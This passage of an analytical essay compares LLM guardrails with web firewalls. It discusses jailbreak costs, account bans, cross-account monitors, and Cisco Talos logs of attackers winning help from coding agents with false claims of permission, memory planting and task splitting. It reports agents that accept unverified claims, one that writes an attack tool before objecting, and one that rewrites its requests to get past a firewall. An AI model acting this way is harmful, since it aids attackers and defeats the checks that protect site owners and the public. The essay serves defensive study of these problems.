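or 34% and 56% for the two attacks on Opus 4. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported losses of up to 91% on school mathematics problems, and found that more capable models did not lose less. On that evidence, a guardrail that forced attackers into elaborate disguises would protect people even when it failed.

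Newer models have weakened this protection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. The tax was lower for Opus partly because stronger models can decode disguised prompts that weaker ones cannot. Even while jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets of questions. The strongest attack in the study also lowered the models' scores very little.

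The tax still averaged 21.8% across all the models on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, it was about 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 that lacked the usual refusals. Small errors may accumulate over such tasks. For example, if a disguise made 7.7% of otherwise successful steps fail, a ten-step task would succeed only 45% as often. Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation, and they studied only one company's models. They advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right, because attackers can choose the methods that reduce the model's performance least.

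A guardrail can also make an attacker's results worse by leaving only weaker models available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block this work, so the researcher did all of it with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. This protection will shrink if the least guarded models keep improving.

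### One provider and thousands of accounts

Most firewall owners saw only the attacks on their own networks, so they could not see someone practising on a private copy of the product. The provider of a hosted model can record every attempt on it and link attempts to accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Some of the rise could reflect changes in what Anthropic detected, since the sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to assess. Even so, few firewall owners could have compiled such a record, and Anthropic used the findings to design safeguards.

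Cloud-based WAFs had already narrowed this difference. Cloudflare could watch attackers find new ways to disguise Log4j exploits across its network and update the rules for all its customers. But a website's visitors don't usually have accounts with the company that filters their requests, so the company has less information for linking a visitor's requests to each other.

Five biological cases in Anthropic's report on misuse show how account evidence can add to a classifier's decision. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. In another case, logins to one account came through proxies that a banned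 "account farm" also used. The account was a relay with more than a dozen customers, one of whom had used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier had allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It concludes that a classifier alone can't separate beneficial from dangerous work in such areas, and that providers also need evidence about users and their institutions.

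Bans did not keep people out for long. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and later used new identities. The platform sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Some of its users reached Claude through services that keep no record of conversations, which left investigators less to examine. In a separate campaign to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Attackers with stolen access keys don't need to open accounts. One political hacker used stolen keys to run a campaign for a month and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners.

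Account enforcement still makes patient testing harder. An attacker who lost each account after 20 attempts would need about 9,900 accounts to match the 198,000 attempts that Anthropic's red-teamers made on its final classifier system. That is too many for most individuals, but only about twice as many as in Alibaba's first pool.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

Someone with many accounts can also divide a harmful project among them so that each conversation looks innocent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this:

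1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its content, and groups it with similar requests from any account.
3. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

This monitor adds up weak signals across users, while the Core Rule Set's scoring adds them up within a single web request. The monitor caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. In two months of red teaming, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack on several accounts.

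These tests simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless share grew, and real services probably have far more harmless conversations for each harmful one than the tests did.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) identifies a limit that better grouping can't remove. It adapts this monitor and keeps the visible traffic the same while changing whether the users behind it are independent or pooling their answers elsewhere. A monitor with only the traffic can't distinguish colluding attackers from a class of students with similar homework. Stronger identity checks would help, but they would also exclude some legitimate users and reduce everyone's privacy.

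### A target that can refuse

A database runs any valid query that its permissions allow, so an injection that gets past the filter usually succeeds. A language model may still refuse a harmful request that its guardrail missed. If the guardrail misses 5% of attacks and the model alone would comply with 10%, then 0.5% succeed, assuming the two fail independently. If the same attacks tend to get past both, the figure could be as high as 5%.

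Models differ in how much protection their refusals provide. *Magnet* (2026) found that splitting a harmful task across several sessions made some models more likely to complete it but made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

The most direct evidence of how refusals work against real attackers comes from Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026. It draws on prompt logs and instruction files collected from machines running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most attackers got what they wanted without sophisticated techniques or encoding. They often just claimed to own the target or have permission to test it, or called the work a hacking contest or a bug bounty. Some also split tasks across sessions, saved a claim of permission in the model's long-term memory, or replaced aggressive terms with neutral ones.

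The models sometimes refused. One would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Another objected to a bulk email plan, partly because it would mislead recipients who had never signed up. When the sender claimed that the recipients were his own former users, the model withdrew its objection without checking. A third resisted helping someone build a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, but only after writing the basic version.

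Cisco Talos uses "guardrails" for all these protections, and the logs it studied don't reliably show whether a classifier or the model's training caused a refusal. It also gives no success rates or total number of logs, so we can't tell from the study how often refusals work. The sample is probably biased toward careless attackers, since they had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

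Claims of permission also show why refusals and guardrails may fail together. The model and the classifier can both understand a plain-language request, but neither can tell whether its claim of permission is true. The claim is therefore ambiguous in Ptacek and Newsham's sense, because only a second source of information can settle it. A better classifier can't supply that information. A provider could get it from a signed contract or a verified account, though many legitimate security researchers would have neither to hand. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that this leaves the models "in a tough spot", because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

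### AI on both sides

Firewall attackers automated their work long before language models. Stonesoft's free tool generated the millions of disguised attacks in Kyöstilä's tests. Such tools combined disguises people had already programmed. A language model can also read an error message, work out what went wrong and write something new. In one of the logs that Cisco Talos recovered, ModSecurity blocked an AI assistant, which then changed its requests to resemble ordinary traffic.

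According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild any detected program until they no longer detected it. Defenders have gained time by publishing new signatures, because attackers had to do more work by hand in response. Anthropic warns that this advantage could disappear.

That group was evading signatures, but people have also automated attacks on language models. An AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the models resisted most automated attacks but still produced hundreds of harmful answers within days, with no human expert directing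 the search.

Defenders can run the same kind of search before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI attacker trained against a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing failures, such as successful prompt injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. It succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios outside its training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

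OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. The company found no loss of ordinary abilities and says the model did not become safer simply by refusing more. The improvement is large, but the failure rate measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT‑Red missed. Even at 0.05%, someone making 2,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

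Automation probably favours the best-funded providers of hosted models. They can attack their own systems as much as they like before release, while outsiders have to work through accounts that the provider can close. OpenAI also keeps GPT‑Red to itself, and trained it with as much computing as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. A business that downloads a guardrail is in a much weaker position, because it can't afford a comparable search for attacks, and an attacker can download the same guardrail and practise on it indefinitely without anyone noticing.

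### How much disguise to expect

The lack of sophisticated evasion in the Talos logs is better evidence of how little these attackers needed it than of what they could do. Attackers have no reason to disguise a request that works in plain language. Disguised attacks on Log4j, likewise, became common only once firewalls had rules against the plain form. The logs therefore don't show that guardrail designers worry too much about elaborate jailbreaks.

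The logs also come almost entirely from cyber operations and fraud, where the same request can be legitimate from one person and criminal from another. A claim of permission is much less plausible when someone asks for help with a nerve agent, and providers guard that subject more strictly. Such claims should work less often there, so a larger share of successful attacks should involve disguise or many hours of expert work.

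Some attackers will avoid the guardrail instead. One attacker that Cisco Talos studied switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model completed the task. Others appeared to be using compromised company accounts, according to Axios. If providers rely more on verified identities to decide whether users have the permission they claim, stolen identities will become more valuable.

Attackers are therefore likely to try things on language models in the same order as they did on web servers. They started with plain attacks because each attempt took little effort and many worked, and both conditions hold for general-purpose models. Sophisticated evasion should become common only where providers have made plain requests fail and attackers can't get the same help from a less protected model.
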